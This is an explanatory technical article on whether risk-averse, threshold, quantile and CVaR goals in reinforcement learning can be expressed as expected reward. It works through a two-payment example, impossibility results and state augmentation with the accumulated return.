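# Expressing risk-averse and quantile objectives as expected reward through state augmentation

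## What is expected cumulative reward, and which goals is it said to leave out?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do from numerical rewards that follow its actions. The standard aim is to maximize the expected total reward, which is the average total across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Two ways of acting can have the same expected total even if one of them occasionally ends in disaster, and people who build systems for surgery, driving or finance tend to care about that difference. Critics of the standard aim have proofs that an expected total often cannot express such concerns. Its defenders answer that it can, for many goals, once the agent's description of its situation includes the reward it has already collected.

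### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ, then receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future.

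One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. Either kind is deterministic if it never randomises. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state.

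An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return, G, is its total reward:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. For tasks that are sure to end, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

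### Why past reward drops out

Write Gₜ for the discounted reward still to come after step t, so that G₀ is the whole return. Then Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The future splits into the next reward and a discounted copy of the same kind of quantity one step on. Let V(s) be the largest expected return that any policy can get starting from state s. The split gives the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

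V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and rewards r. The equation turns a problem about whole courses of action into a set of one-step problems. Someone who knows V can act optimally by looking a single step ahead.

For the can-collecting robot with a full battery, suppose that searching brings x cans on average and leaves the charge high with probability q, and that waiting brings y cans and uses no charge. The equation becomes

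V(high) = max { x + γ[ qV(high) + (1−q)V(low) ], y + γV(high) }

The action that maximizes expected cumulative reward does not depend on how many cans are already in the bin, so a robot with fifty cans should do the same thing as a robot with none.

An agent maximizing expected return can ignore the reward it has already collected. This is a special property of expected sums. Partway through an episode, the return is C + γᵗGₜ, where C is the accumulated return, the (discounted) reward collected so far. The average of this, given everything that has happened, is C + γᵗE[Gₜ]. The agent can no longer change C, so C adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect which is best. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, make the same point about an amount c that the agent holds at the outset: the best achievable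 value of E[c + G] is c plus the best achievable value of E[G].

The recursion also depends on being able to compute an average in stages. Averaging the return that follows each possible next state, and then averaging those results weighted by each state's probability, gives the overall average. This is why the single number V(s′) can stand in for everything that might happen after s′. Medians lack this property, since the median of several medians is generally not the overall median.

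When the state is Markov, an agent maximizing expected return gains nothing from remembering its history. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, state the standard result that some Markov policy always does at least as well as every history-dependent one. But if a curved function f is applied to the return, E[f(C + γᵗGₜ)] no longer separates into a part about the past and a part about the future, so the reward already collected, C, can change what the agent should do next.

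### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. The hypothesis is about what rewards can express, not whether a given algorithm can find a good policy.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) use preferences to define the phrase "well thought of" in the reward hypothesis precisely. A goal ranks policies by the histories they are likely to produce, and the hypothesis becomes the claim that some reward and some discount always reproduce that ranking. They also argue that if the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy described it, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

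The question also matters in practice, because designers use rewards to tell these systems what to do. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) picture a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, who sees only a reward signal and not the task itself. Sutton and Barto warn in their textbook that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Alice could fix that error by rewarding winning instead. But if no reward matches what she wants, she needs a different kind of objective or a different description of the problem. Systems that infer a reward from human behaviour or judgments would have the same problem. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that most such systems fit a single Markov reward to their data, which assumes that a suitable one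 exists.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a match. A lenient test requires only that the policy Alice wants be optimal under the reward. Skalse and Abate observe that this makes the question nearly trivial, because any one deterministic Markov policy is optimal under some Markov reward. They prefer to require the whole policy ordering, the ranking of all policies from best to worst, because learning in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, so in practice the reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too. The stricter test is reasonable for that purpose, though it also makes failure easier to prove.

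Researchers disagree about the hypothesis, even some who have worked together. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021), who argued that reward is enough to explain intelligence, wrote that a scalar reward can represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities", among other things. Vamplew and colleagues (2021) quote this passage in *Scalar reward is not enough*, while disputing the claim that reward is enough. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

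### Goals about risk

The goals most often cited against the hypothesis concern risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns either 11 or 0 with equal chance. The second has the higher mean, 5.5, but it would be natural to prefer the first.

One way to capture that preference is to choose a function f and maximise the expected utility, E[f(G)]. The objective is risk-averse if f is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with money. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Setting f to the square root reproduces this choice, because the certain sum then scores about 949 and the gamble about 707.

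A threshold probability is the chance that the return reaches a target v:

P(G ≥ v)

The probability that the return is at least v is itself an expected utility, with f equal to 1 when the return is at least v and 0 otherwise. Maximizing it suits goals of the form "succeed with high probability", but whether it favors caution depends on the target. With a target of 5, the steady policy is better because it always succeeds, while the gamble succeeds half the time. With a target of 6, the steady policy never succeeds, so the gamble is better.

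A quantile objective fixes the probability and asks for the best target. For a tolerated failure rate τ, it maximises

q(τ) = the largest v such that P(G ≥ v) ≥ 1 − τ

With τ = 0.1, this is the highest return that the policy reaches at least nine times in ten, which is 5 for the steady policy and 0 for the gamble. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a closely related measure from finance. Godbout and Durand define it at level α as the smallest z such that P(G ≤ z) ≥ α. The two measures agree for most distributions and levels, but they can differ when the return takes only a few values. The gamble reaches 11 with probability exactly one half, so its q(0.5) is 11, while its VaR at level 0.5 is 0. Such ties are common in small worked examples, so it helps to check which definition an author uses.

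A quantile ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. A policy that earns 5 nine times in ten and loses 1,000 otherwise has the same q(0.1) as the steady policy. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, was designed to notice the difference. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(β) dβ

For the policy that sometimes loses 1,000, CVaR at level 0.1 is −1,000. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α shrinks towards 0. Godbout and Durand describe it as the gold standard among risk measures in banking regulation, and much of the work on risk-averse reinforcement learning uses it. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also lists variance, Gini deviation (another measure of spread) and VaR among the common choices.

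When the return varies continuously, CVaR is the mean of G given that G is no higher than its VaR. With discrete returns this shortcut can fail, because the cut-off may split the probability of a single outcome. For the gamble at α = 0.8, the worst 80% of outcomes consists of all the zeros (50%) and part of the elevens (30%), so CVaR is 0.3 × 11 / 0.8, or 4.125. The shortcut would include all the elevens and give 5.5. The integral also shows how cautious the objective is at a given α. The steady policy has a CVaR of 5 at every level, and the gamble's CVaR is higher only when α exceeds 11/12.

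Unlike threshold probabilities, the quantile and CVaR are not, as they stand, averages of one fixed function of the return. All of these goals are evaluated once, on the return of the whole episode. Researchers call this static risk, as opposed to nested risk, which applies a risk measure again at every step.

Sign conventions vary, which causes a lot of confusion. Here higher returns are better, so the bad outcomes are in the lower tail, and a smaller α means more caution. For writers who measure losses, the bad outcomes are in the upper tail, and some of them write 0.95 for the level called 0.05 here.

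### The two-payment example

A small example illustrates the dispute. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 4, decided by a fair coin. It then reaches the same decision state whichever way the coin fell, and chooses between two actions, Safe and Risky. Safe gives a reward of 2, and Risky gives 6 or 0 with equal probability. The episode then ends. There is no discounting, so the return is the sum of the two rewards. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which the first reward is 0 or 1 by chance and the agent then chooses the second.

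That both results of the coin lead to the same state is essential to the example. The first payment has no influence on what Safe and Risky pay, so the decision state has the Markov property without any record of it. An agent with a memory can still recall the coin, however, and act on it. That gives four deterministic history-dependent policies:

| Policy | Distribution of the return | Mean |
|---|---|---|
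| Safe always | 2 or 6, each with probability 1/2 | 4 |
| Risky always | 0, 4, 6 or 10, each with probability 1/4 | 5 |
| Safe after 0, Risky after 4 | 2 with probability 1/2; 4 or 10, each with probability 1/4 | 4.5 |
| Risky after 0, Safe after 4 | 0 with probability 1/4; 6 with probability 3/4 | 4.5 |

Always choosing Risky gives the highest expected return. The Bellman equation shows this in one step, because at the decision state Risky is worth 3 on average and Safe is worth 2, and the coin's reward adds the same amount to both. Each of the two mixed policies chooses Safe after one coin result and Risky after the other, so it gives up an average of 1 point half the time and has a mean return of 4.5.

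Only the first two rows of the table are Markov policies. A Markov policy may also randomise, say by picking Risky 30% of the time, but the probability must be the same after a payment of 0 as after a payment of 4. Only an agent that knows what the coin paid can follow the policies in the last two rows.

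## Why can no reward on the original state express these goals?

Critics argue that some Markov policy always maximises the expected return, but goals about risk can require different actions in the same state after different histories, in which case no Markov policy is optimal for those goals. The two-payment example shows this exactly.

### Different actions in the same state

Suppose the goal is to maximise the probability of a return of at least 6, and let a Markov policy choose Risky with probability p. Half the time the coin pays 0. The agent then reaches 6 only if it chooses Risky and Risky pays 6, which has probability p/2. The other half of the time the coin pays 4. Safe then reaches 6 for certain and Risky reaches it half the time, so the probability is (1 − p) + p/2, or 1 − p/2. Putting the two halves together gives

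P(G ≥ 6) = ½ · p/2 + ½ · (1 − p/2) = 1/2

The p cancels, so every Markov policy, randomised or not, reaches 6 with probability exactly 1/2. An agent that chooses Risky after 0 and Safe after 4 reaches it with probability ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4. Risky is the only way to reach 6 after a payment of 0, but it lowers the chance of reaching 6 after a payment of 4. A Markov policy must choose Risky equally often in both cases, so any increase in its chance of success after a 0 is offset by an equal decrease after a 4.

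The other goals about risk show the same gap, though the size varies:

| Goal | Best value with a Markov policy | Best value with memory of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| P(G ≥ 6) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Quantile q(1/4) | 4 | 6 |
| CVaR at level 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| E[√G] | 1.93 | 2.00 |

For the top three rows, the best policy is Risky after 0 and Safe after 4. For the square-root utility, it is the reverse, Safe after 0 and Risky after 4, because risk reduces expected utility more when the agent could end with nothing than when it is sure to end with at least 4.

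Replacing the payments with other numbers doesn't help if those numbers depend only on the state and action. Let k be the average new reward from the first step, a the average for Safe and b the average for Risky. Always choosing Safe is then worth k + a, and always choosing Risky is worth k + b. Both of the policies that use the coin are worth k + (a + b)/2, so they tie under every Markov reward, although one reaches 6 three times as often as the other. Their value is midway between k + a and k + b, so the policy that the designer wants can be optimal only when a equals b, in which case all the policies are optimal.

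The underlying fact is that memory makes new distributions of outcomes possible. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines preferences over distributions of trajectories instead of over policies for this reason, since no Markov policy can produce some of the distributions that a policy with memory can. (A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a run.)

### Building risk aversion into the reward

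A designer could try to write risk aversion into the reward by replacing a reward R₁, whose return is G₁, with a second reward R₂ whose return G₂ always equals f(G₁) for some concave f. If such an R₂ existed, an ordinary learning algorithm could maximise the expectation of G₂.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible when the discount is at least 0.5. Their theorem concerns two Markov rewards on the same states and actions. If the two returns rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, then

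G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some constants a and b, with b positive. Such a relation is affine, meaning that its graph is a straight line. A straight line leaves every comparison between averages unchanged, so R₂ favours the same policies as R₁ and adds no caution. An increasing, curved f would keep the ranking of trajectories while breaking the straight line, which the theorem forbids. Skalse and Abate apply this to the standard risk-averse utilities: the exponential −e^(−αG), powers of G, the logarithm ln G, and the quadratic G − αG². No Markov reward has any of these as its return, unless the original reward was trivial to begin with.

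Changing the rewards to make an agent cautious can break ties between trajectories with equal returns. With a discount of 0.5 and possible rewards of 0, 1 and 4 per step, a trajectory that earns 1 at every step has a return of 2. So does a trajectory that earns 4 at its second step and 0 at every other step. Taking the square root of each reward to make the agent cautious changes the possible rewards to 0, 1 and 2. The first trajectory still has a return of 2, but the second now has a return of 1, so the ranking has changed. If the lowest reward stays at 0, preserving the tie requires the highest reward to be exactly four times the middle one, as it was originally.

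The same reasoning determines every other reward. When the discount is at least 0.5, every return between the two extremes equals the return of some sequence of best and worst steps. Each intermediate reward therefore ties with such a sequence, which determines its value relative to the extremes and leaves the designer to choose only the scale and zero point. Skalse and Abate prove this geometrically. They describe a trajectory by the discounted number of times each state–action pair occurs, which makes the return a linear function of those counts, and show that trajectories built from any two pairs fill the line between them.

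Below 0.5 that line has gaps. With a discount of 1/3, for example, the best step's discounted count is at least 1 if the trajectory starts with that step and at most 1/2 if it doesn't, so no count falls between 1/2 and 1. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs the condition, and note that the discount is typically 0.9 or more in practice. Some such condition is necessary. With a discount of 0.1, rewards of 0, 5 and 10 rank all trajectories exactly as rewards of 0, 6 and 10 do, even though the two returns are not affinely related, because the earliest difference in reward between two trajectories always outweighs all later ones.

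This loophole does not help with risk aversion, because curved utilities fail at every discount for a simpler reason. Under a curved utility, the gain from a better continuation depends on the reward already collected, which it does not under a Markov reward. In the two-payment example, raising the second payment from 2 to 6 adds about 1.04 to the square root of the return after a payment of 0, but only about 0.71 after a payment of 4. For the goal of reaching 6, the same improvement turns failure into success after a payment of 0, adding 1, but adds nothing after a payment of 4. This argument is useful for threshold goals because they treat many different returns as equal, so the theorem about rankings does not cover them directly.

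Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including many that a particular environment would never produce. They report an exception for environments that are trees, where only one route leads to each state. If rewards also stop at the ends of the branches, G₂ can be any transformation of G₁. In a tree, the current state determines the whole history that led to it, so a reward that depends only on the state can still depend on the past. The two-payment example would become a tree if each result of the coin flip led to its own decision state.

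They give little weight to the exception because the designer would need a detailed map of the environment to write such a reward, and the same reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere. Reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unmapped environments. This is a reasonable complaint about designing rewards by hand, but in making it they concede that a Markov reward can express a curved utility when the state carries enough information.

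### Three meanings of "express"

How much the proofs establish depends on which of three meanings "express" has, and a small change to the two-payment example distinguishes them. In the changed version, the agent chooses the first payment, 0 or 4, instead of a coin deciding it. Either choice leads to the same decision state, where the agent chooses Safe or Risky as before. The goal is to maximise the expected square root of the return.

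In the weakest sense, a reward expresses a goal if it makes the right policy optimal in one environment. Here the best policy is to take 4 and then choose Risky, with an expected utility of 2.58. The original payments already make that policy optimal, so they express the goal in this sense. Skalse and Abate show that a reward makes any deterministic Markov policy optimal if it gives 0 for the wanted action in each state and −1 for every other action. This method doesn't extend to policies that must randomise or that need memory. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy. The original example with the coin needs memory, so no reward on the original state expresses its goal even in this weakest sense.

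A stricter meaning of "express" requires the reward to reproduce the whole policy ordering in one environment. Risky is better than Safe after taking 4, by 2.58 to 2.45, but worse after taking 0, by 1.22 to 1.41. A Markov reward gives Safe and Risky one average value each, so the action that is ahead after 4 is also ahead after 0. No Markov reward can therefore produce this ordering, even though many identify the correct best policy.

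In the strictest sense, a reward expresses a goal only if it produces the right ordering in every environment. Suppose two environments have the same states and actions, but one begins in a state with a payoff of 0 and the other in a state with a payoff of 4. Both then lead to the usual decision state. A reward that favours Safe works in one and a reward that favours Risky works in the other, but no single reward works in both. Skalse and Abate call a reward "contingently equivalent" to a goal if it gives the same ordering in one given environment, and "robustly equivalent" if it does so in all of them.

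Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on which policies it must rank. Formal work on policy orderings mostly ranks only Markov policies. Under that restriction, the threshold goal in the coin version is trivially expressible, because every Markov policy reaches 6 with probability 1/2 and a reward of zero everywhere ranks them all equally. The failure appears only when policies with memory are included. In the version where the agent chooses the first payment, the conflict already arises among Markov policies.

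### What the critics test

Skalse and Abate generally use the policy ordering in one environment, but their risk theorem is closer to the every-environment test because it compares trajectories that may be impossible in the environment at hand. The theorem therefore does not rule out a reward that ranks policies correctly in a particular environment without its return matching f(G₁) everywhere. The coin example rules out such a reward in at least one environment.

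Abel and colleagues fix an environment and let the designer describe a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of fixed length. For each kind, they find a task that no Markov reward captures. One counterexample is close to a technicality, since the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. A more telling one has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason, because any reward that favours all four consistent directions also favours mixtures of them.

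These cases have nothing to do with risk, but Abel and colleagues also measured how common such failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want. A designer can check a particular case with the efficient algorithm they provide, which either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

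*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) gives the broadest comparison, covering 17 ways of specifying an objective. It says that one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can match all the other's policy orderings. This test is more lenient than requiring one reward for all environments, because the designer may choose a new reward for each. Even so, Markov rewards cannot express every objective of the form E[f(G)]. The analysis covers only Markov policies, but the result also holds for policies with memory, because adding policies to a ranking cannot make it easier to reproduce.

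This result is less specific to risk than it may look, because Subramani and colleagues allow f to be any function, however jagged. They can then choose rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so f can assign each trajectory any score. They acknowledge that a computer with finite precision could not do this. The evidence about ordinary concave utilities comes from the risk theorem and examples like those above.

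In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues argue more informally and do not define "express". Most of their case concerns conflicting objectives. A fixed weighted sum of objectives can miss some of the best compromises, and a single number cannot represent strict priorities, where a lower-priority objective matters only when options tie on a higher one. They extend the argument to risk in one sentence, so the paper is weak support for the claim about risk. Later work makes the point about priorities more precise. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several only when the objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition on preferences under which a reward needs two ranked components instead of one number.

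Bowling and colleagues instead characterise the expressible goals by axioms on preferences, including the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use both lines of work to argue that a reward has no meaning by itself. A reward of 7 is like a word in a language, and its meaning is the ranking of policies it helps to produce. That ranking depends on the numbers, how the rewards combine, and what the agent can observe. Abel and Ho mention "stock-augmented" decision-making, in which the agent's state also includes its accumulated return, as one variation worth exploring.

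## How does recording the accumulated return restore the expected-reward form?

In the two-payment example, a reward on the decision state cannot depend on what the coin paid. Including the payment in the state fixes this. Once the state contains the accumulated return, a designer can write any expected utility E[f(G)] as an ordinary expected sum of rewards, at least for tasks that are sure to end and have no discounting.

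### The telescoping reward

The new state is a pair (s, C), where s is the original state and C is the accumulated return, which starts at 0. When the environment pays a reward r, the agent updates C to C′ = C + r. The designer then replaces r with a new reward,

f(C′) − f(C)

which is the amount by which the latest payment raised f. Over an episode of n steps, the new rewards add up to

[f(C₁) − f(C₀)] + [f(C₂) − f(C₁)] + … + [f(Cₙ) − f(Cₙ₋₁)] = f(Cₙ) − f(C₀)

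The new rewards form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first and last. Since Cₙ is the return G and C₀ is 0, their expected total is E[f(G)] − f(0), which is the original objective minus a constant.

The pair (s, C) has the Markov property. The current state and action determine the probabilities of s′ and r, and r determines C′. The new problem is therefore an ordinary MDP, and some Markov policy on the pairs does at least as well as every history-dependent policy. The Bellman equation becomes

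V(s, C) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ f(C + r) − f(C) + V(s′, C + r) ]

If f(x) = x, the new reward is just r, and V no longer depends on C.

The telescoping sum holds for every policy, and the new reward doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. The new reward therefore reproduces the whole policy ordering in every such environment, which is the strictest of the three meanings of "express". This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which compares two rewards on the same states, while augmentation changes the states. Augmentation is closer to their exception for trees, where the state determines the whole history. The pair (s, C) needs fewer states than a tree because it merges histories that reach the same state with the same total. Ten coin flips that each pay 0 or 1 have 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible totals.

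A designer can also give no reward until the end and then give f(C) as a single terminal reward, which produces the same ordering. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses this version to compute the probability that the total stays at or below a level λ. The state records what remains of λ after each reward is subtracted, and the terminal reward is 1 if the remainder is not negative and 0 otherwise.

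C must record the reward the agent actually received. Replacing a random reward with its average is a common simplification that leaves the expected return unchanged but can change the distribution of returns. In the two-payment example, it would turn the coin into a sure payment of 2 and Risky into a sure payment of 3. The return would then always be 4 or 5, and a goal of 6 would look impossible. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show this distortion in a stock-control problem with random demand. They avoid it by making the latest transition, including its reward, part of the state.

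### Reaching 6 in the two-payment example

For the goal of a return of at least 6, f(x) is 1 when x is at least 6 and 0 otherwise. The new reward is therefore 1 when the accumulated return rises to 6 or more. Working backwards, the agent first compares its two actions at each augmented decision state:

| Augmented state | Expected new reward for Safe | Expected new reward for Risky | Best action |
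|---|---|---|---|
| (decision, 0) | 0, since C becomes 2 | 1/2, since C becomes 6 or 0 | Risky |
| (decision, 4) | 1, since C becomes 6 | 1/2, since C becomes 10 or 4 | Safe |

The coin's payment leaves C at 0 or 4, both below 6, so it earns no new reward. The value at the start is therefore ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4, the best an agent with memory can achieve.

The backward calculation works because the overall probability of success is an average of the probabilities at the states the agent may reach. In *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel give this as the reason threshold goals suit dynamic programming. Raising the chance of success in one augmented state never requires lowering it in another.

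The same method works for the square-root utility. It selects Safe after a payment of 0, which earns a new reward of 1.41, and Risky after a payment of 4, which earns 0.58 on average. The coin earns a new reward of 2 when it pays 4, so it contributes 1 on average. The expected total is 1 + ½ · 1.41 + ½ · 0.58, or 2.00, which matches the earlier comparison of policies.

In tasks with negative rewards, the accumulated return can fall back below the target. The formula then gives a new reward of −1, which cancels the 1 that the agent earned for reaching the target. Without this penalty, the bonus would encourage the agent to cross the target repeatedly.

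Putting the target in the starting value of C instead of in f is often convenient. For a target of 6, the agent starts at C = −6, and f(x) is 1 when x is at least 0. Changing the target then changes only the starting value, so one policy on the augmented state can serve many targets. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an agent that should collect exactly three apples, each worth a reward of 1. They set f(x) = −|x| and start the agent at −3. Under the telescoping formula, each of the first three apples earns a new reward of 1 and each further apple earns −1. An agent that starts at −2 should stop after two apples.

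### Discounting

With discounting, the agent needs to know how much future rewards will count as well as how much it has collected. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is 2 short of its target. A reward of 2 at the first step would be enough to reach the target, but at the eleventh step the agent would need a reward of about 5.7, because rewards at that step count for only about 35% of their original value.

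Ávila Pires and colleagues deal with this by restating the accumulated return at its current value. Their update is

C′ = (C + r)/γ

and they call the resulting quantity the agent's stock. An agent that starts 2 short and earns nothing has a stock of −2, then −2.22, then −2.47, and after ten steps about −5.7. At every step t, the stock satisfies

C₀ + G = γᵗ(Cₜ + Gₜ)

where Gₜ is the discounted reward still to come. The stock and the future reward together therefore determine the final result, apart from the factor γᵗ.

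That factor matters because the agent knows its stock but not necessarily how many steps have passed. It can rank its options by E[f(Cₜ + Gₜ)], whereas the objective is the average of f(γᵗ(Cₜ + Gₜ)). The two rankings agree if some number α, with 0 < α ≤ 1, satisfies

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1−α)f(0)

for every c. In words, multiplying c by γ multiplies the distance of f(c) from f(0) by α. Taking averages of both sides shows that shrinking every outcome by γ changes the expected utility of every option in the same straight-line way, so the ranking is unaffected.

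| f(x) | α that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|
| x (the ordinary mean) | γ |
| −\|x\| (distance from a target) | γ |
| −x² (squared distance from a target) | γ² |
| 1 if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 (reaching a target) | 1 only |
| −e^(−λx) (exponential utility) | none, if γ < 1 |

When the condition holds, Theorem 20 of Ávila Pires and colleagues gives the new reward

αf(C′) − f(C) + (1−α)f(0)

The new problem uses α as its discount instead of γ. By the condition, this reward equals f(C + r) − f(C), so it is still the increase in f caused by the latest payment. The discounted sum of the new rewards over n steps telescopes to

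αⁿf(Cₙ) + (1−αⁿ)f(0) − f(C₀)

Applying the condition n times turns the first two terms into f(γⁿCₙ), which is f applied to the starting stock plus the discounted return so far. The expected total is therefore E[f(C₀ + G)] − f(C₀), so the new reward again ranks all policies correctly.

For example, suppose the agent aims for a discounted return of 5 with f(x) = −x² and γ = 0.9, so α is 0.81. The agent first receives 4, which raises its stock from −5 to −1 and gives a reward of 25 − 1 = 24. Rescaling changes the stock to −1.11. The agent then receives 2, which raises the stock to 0.89 and gives a reward of about 0.44. Discounting this reward by 0.81 gives 0.36, so the total is 24.36. The discounted return computed directly is 4 + 0.9 · 2 = 5.8, which exceeds the target by 0.8. Its utility is −0.64, and subtracting the starting utility of −25 gives the same total.

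For tasks with a fixed maximum length, the theorem also requires the new rewards to have a bounded average size. For tasks that can go on forever with γ below 1, it instead requires f to be Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness never exceeds some fixed limit. The functions x and −|x| are Lipschitz, but −x² becomes steeper without limit, so the theorem covers it only for tasks with a fixed maximum length. The theorem's converse rules out this kind of reward for other objectives.

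### Threshold goals without a time limit

Threshold goals satisfy the scaling condition only with α = 1, because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign. Theorem 20 requires α < 1 whenever γ < 1, so it does not strictly cover threshold goals with discounting. The method still works over a bounded number of steps, because with α = 1 the new rewards add up to f(Cₙ) − f(C₀), and Cₙ is at least 0 exactly when the discounted return reaches the target. Ávila Pires and colleagues also list threshold goals among those that dynamic programming can solve for tasks of bounded length. The target must be included in the starting stock, since a threshold in f at any point other than 0 violates the scaling condition.

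The guarantee fails over an infinite discounted horizon. Ávila Pires and colleagues show this with an example that has two states and two actions. The agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it where it is, or stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The goal is a return above 0. Stopping after any number of steps achieves this, because the discounted reward is always positive, so the two actions tie at every step. If the agent always breaks the tie by waiting, it never receives the reward and is certain to fail, even though each decision looks optimal given the value of what could follow. An agent maximizing the ordinary discounted return would not face this tie, because waiting reduces the discounted reward.

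The jump in f also breaks the telescoping sum. Suppose γ is 0.9, the target is 10, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Its total return is exactly 10, so it succeeds, but its return after any finite number of steps is below 10. The stock starts at −10, and the update gives (−10 + 1)/0.9, which is −10 again. The stock therefore never reaches 0, and the agent never receives the new reward of 1. A Lipschitz f avoids this problem because it has no jumps.

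Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz requirement is necessary. Dynamic programming can provably fail for functions with jumps. For −x², which is continuous but not Lipschitz, they found an example in which the computed values fail to converge uniformly, but none in which dynamic programming chooses a bad policy.

### Tracking time as well

Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014), avoid the scaling condition by storing two numbers. As Ávila Pires and colleagues describe it, their state includes the discounted return so far, D, and the current discount weight, z = γᵗ. The updates are

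D′ = D + zr and z′ = γz

With both numbers in the state, the agent can compute what any future payment will add to the final return. The rewards f(D′) − f(D), with no further discounting, then telescope to f(Dₙ) − f(D₀) for any f, though Bäuerle and Rieder work with continuous, increasing functions. Ávila Pires and colleagues only hypothesize that the second number makes the condition unnecessary, but for tasks of bounded length the telescoping sum shows it directly. Adding this number makes the state larger, since the agent must distinguish situations that differ only in z.

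*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) keeps a single stock but lets the policy depend on the time step. For tasks with a known, finite length, this removes the scaling condition, so the method covers exponential utilities that Theorem 20 excludes under discounting. It also allows discounts that don't shrink by a constant factor. For example, one form of hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t), so the first step of delay halves the reward's weight, while the tenth reduces the remaining weight by only one eleventh.

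The effect of discounting can depend on the agent's attitude to risk. Moghimi and colleagues computed the best of six destinations in a small grid for three attitudes to risk and two kinds of discounting, and each of the six combinations had a different best destination. Switching from a constant discount of 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer destination and both risk-averse agents choose a farther one.

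For infinite horizons, they offer an approximation in which the agent eventually switches to maximizing the ordinary mean. If the discount weights have a finite sum, rewards far in the future can change the return only slightly. If f is also smooth and increasing, it is nearly a straight line over such a small range, so the agent loses little by switching. For exponential utility, they prove that the loss is at most proportional to the square of the total discount weight remaining at the switch.

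### Why exponential utility needs no record

Exponential utility is f(x) = −e^(−λx), where a larger positive λ means more caution. Without discounting, the accumulated return separates from the future as a factor:

E[f(C + Gₜ)] = e^(−λC) · E[f(Gₜ)]

The factor e^(−λC) is positive and the same for every action, so it cannot change which action is best. Defourny and colleagues describe this as a sensitivity to risk that doesn't vary with the agent's current wealth.

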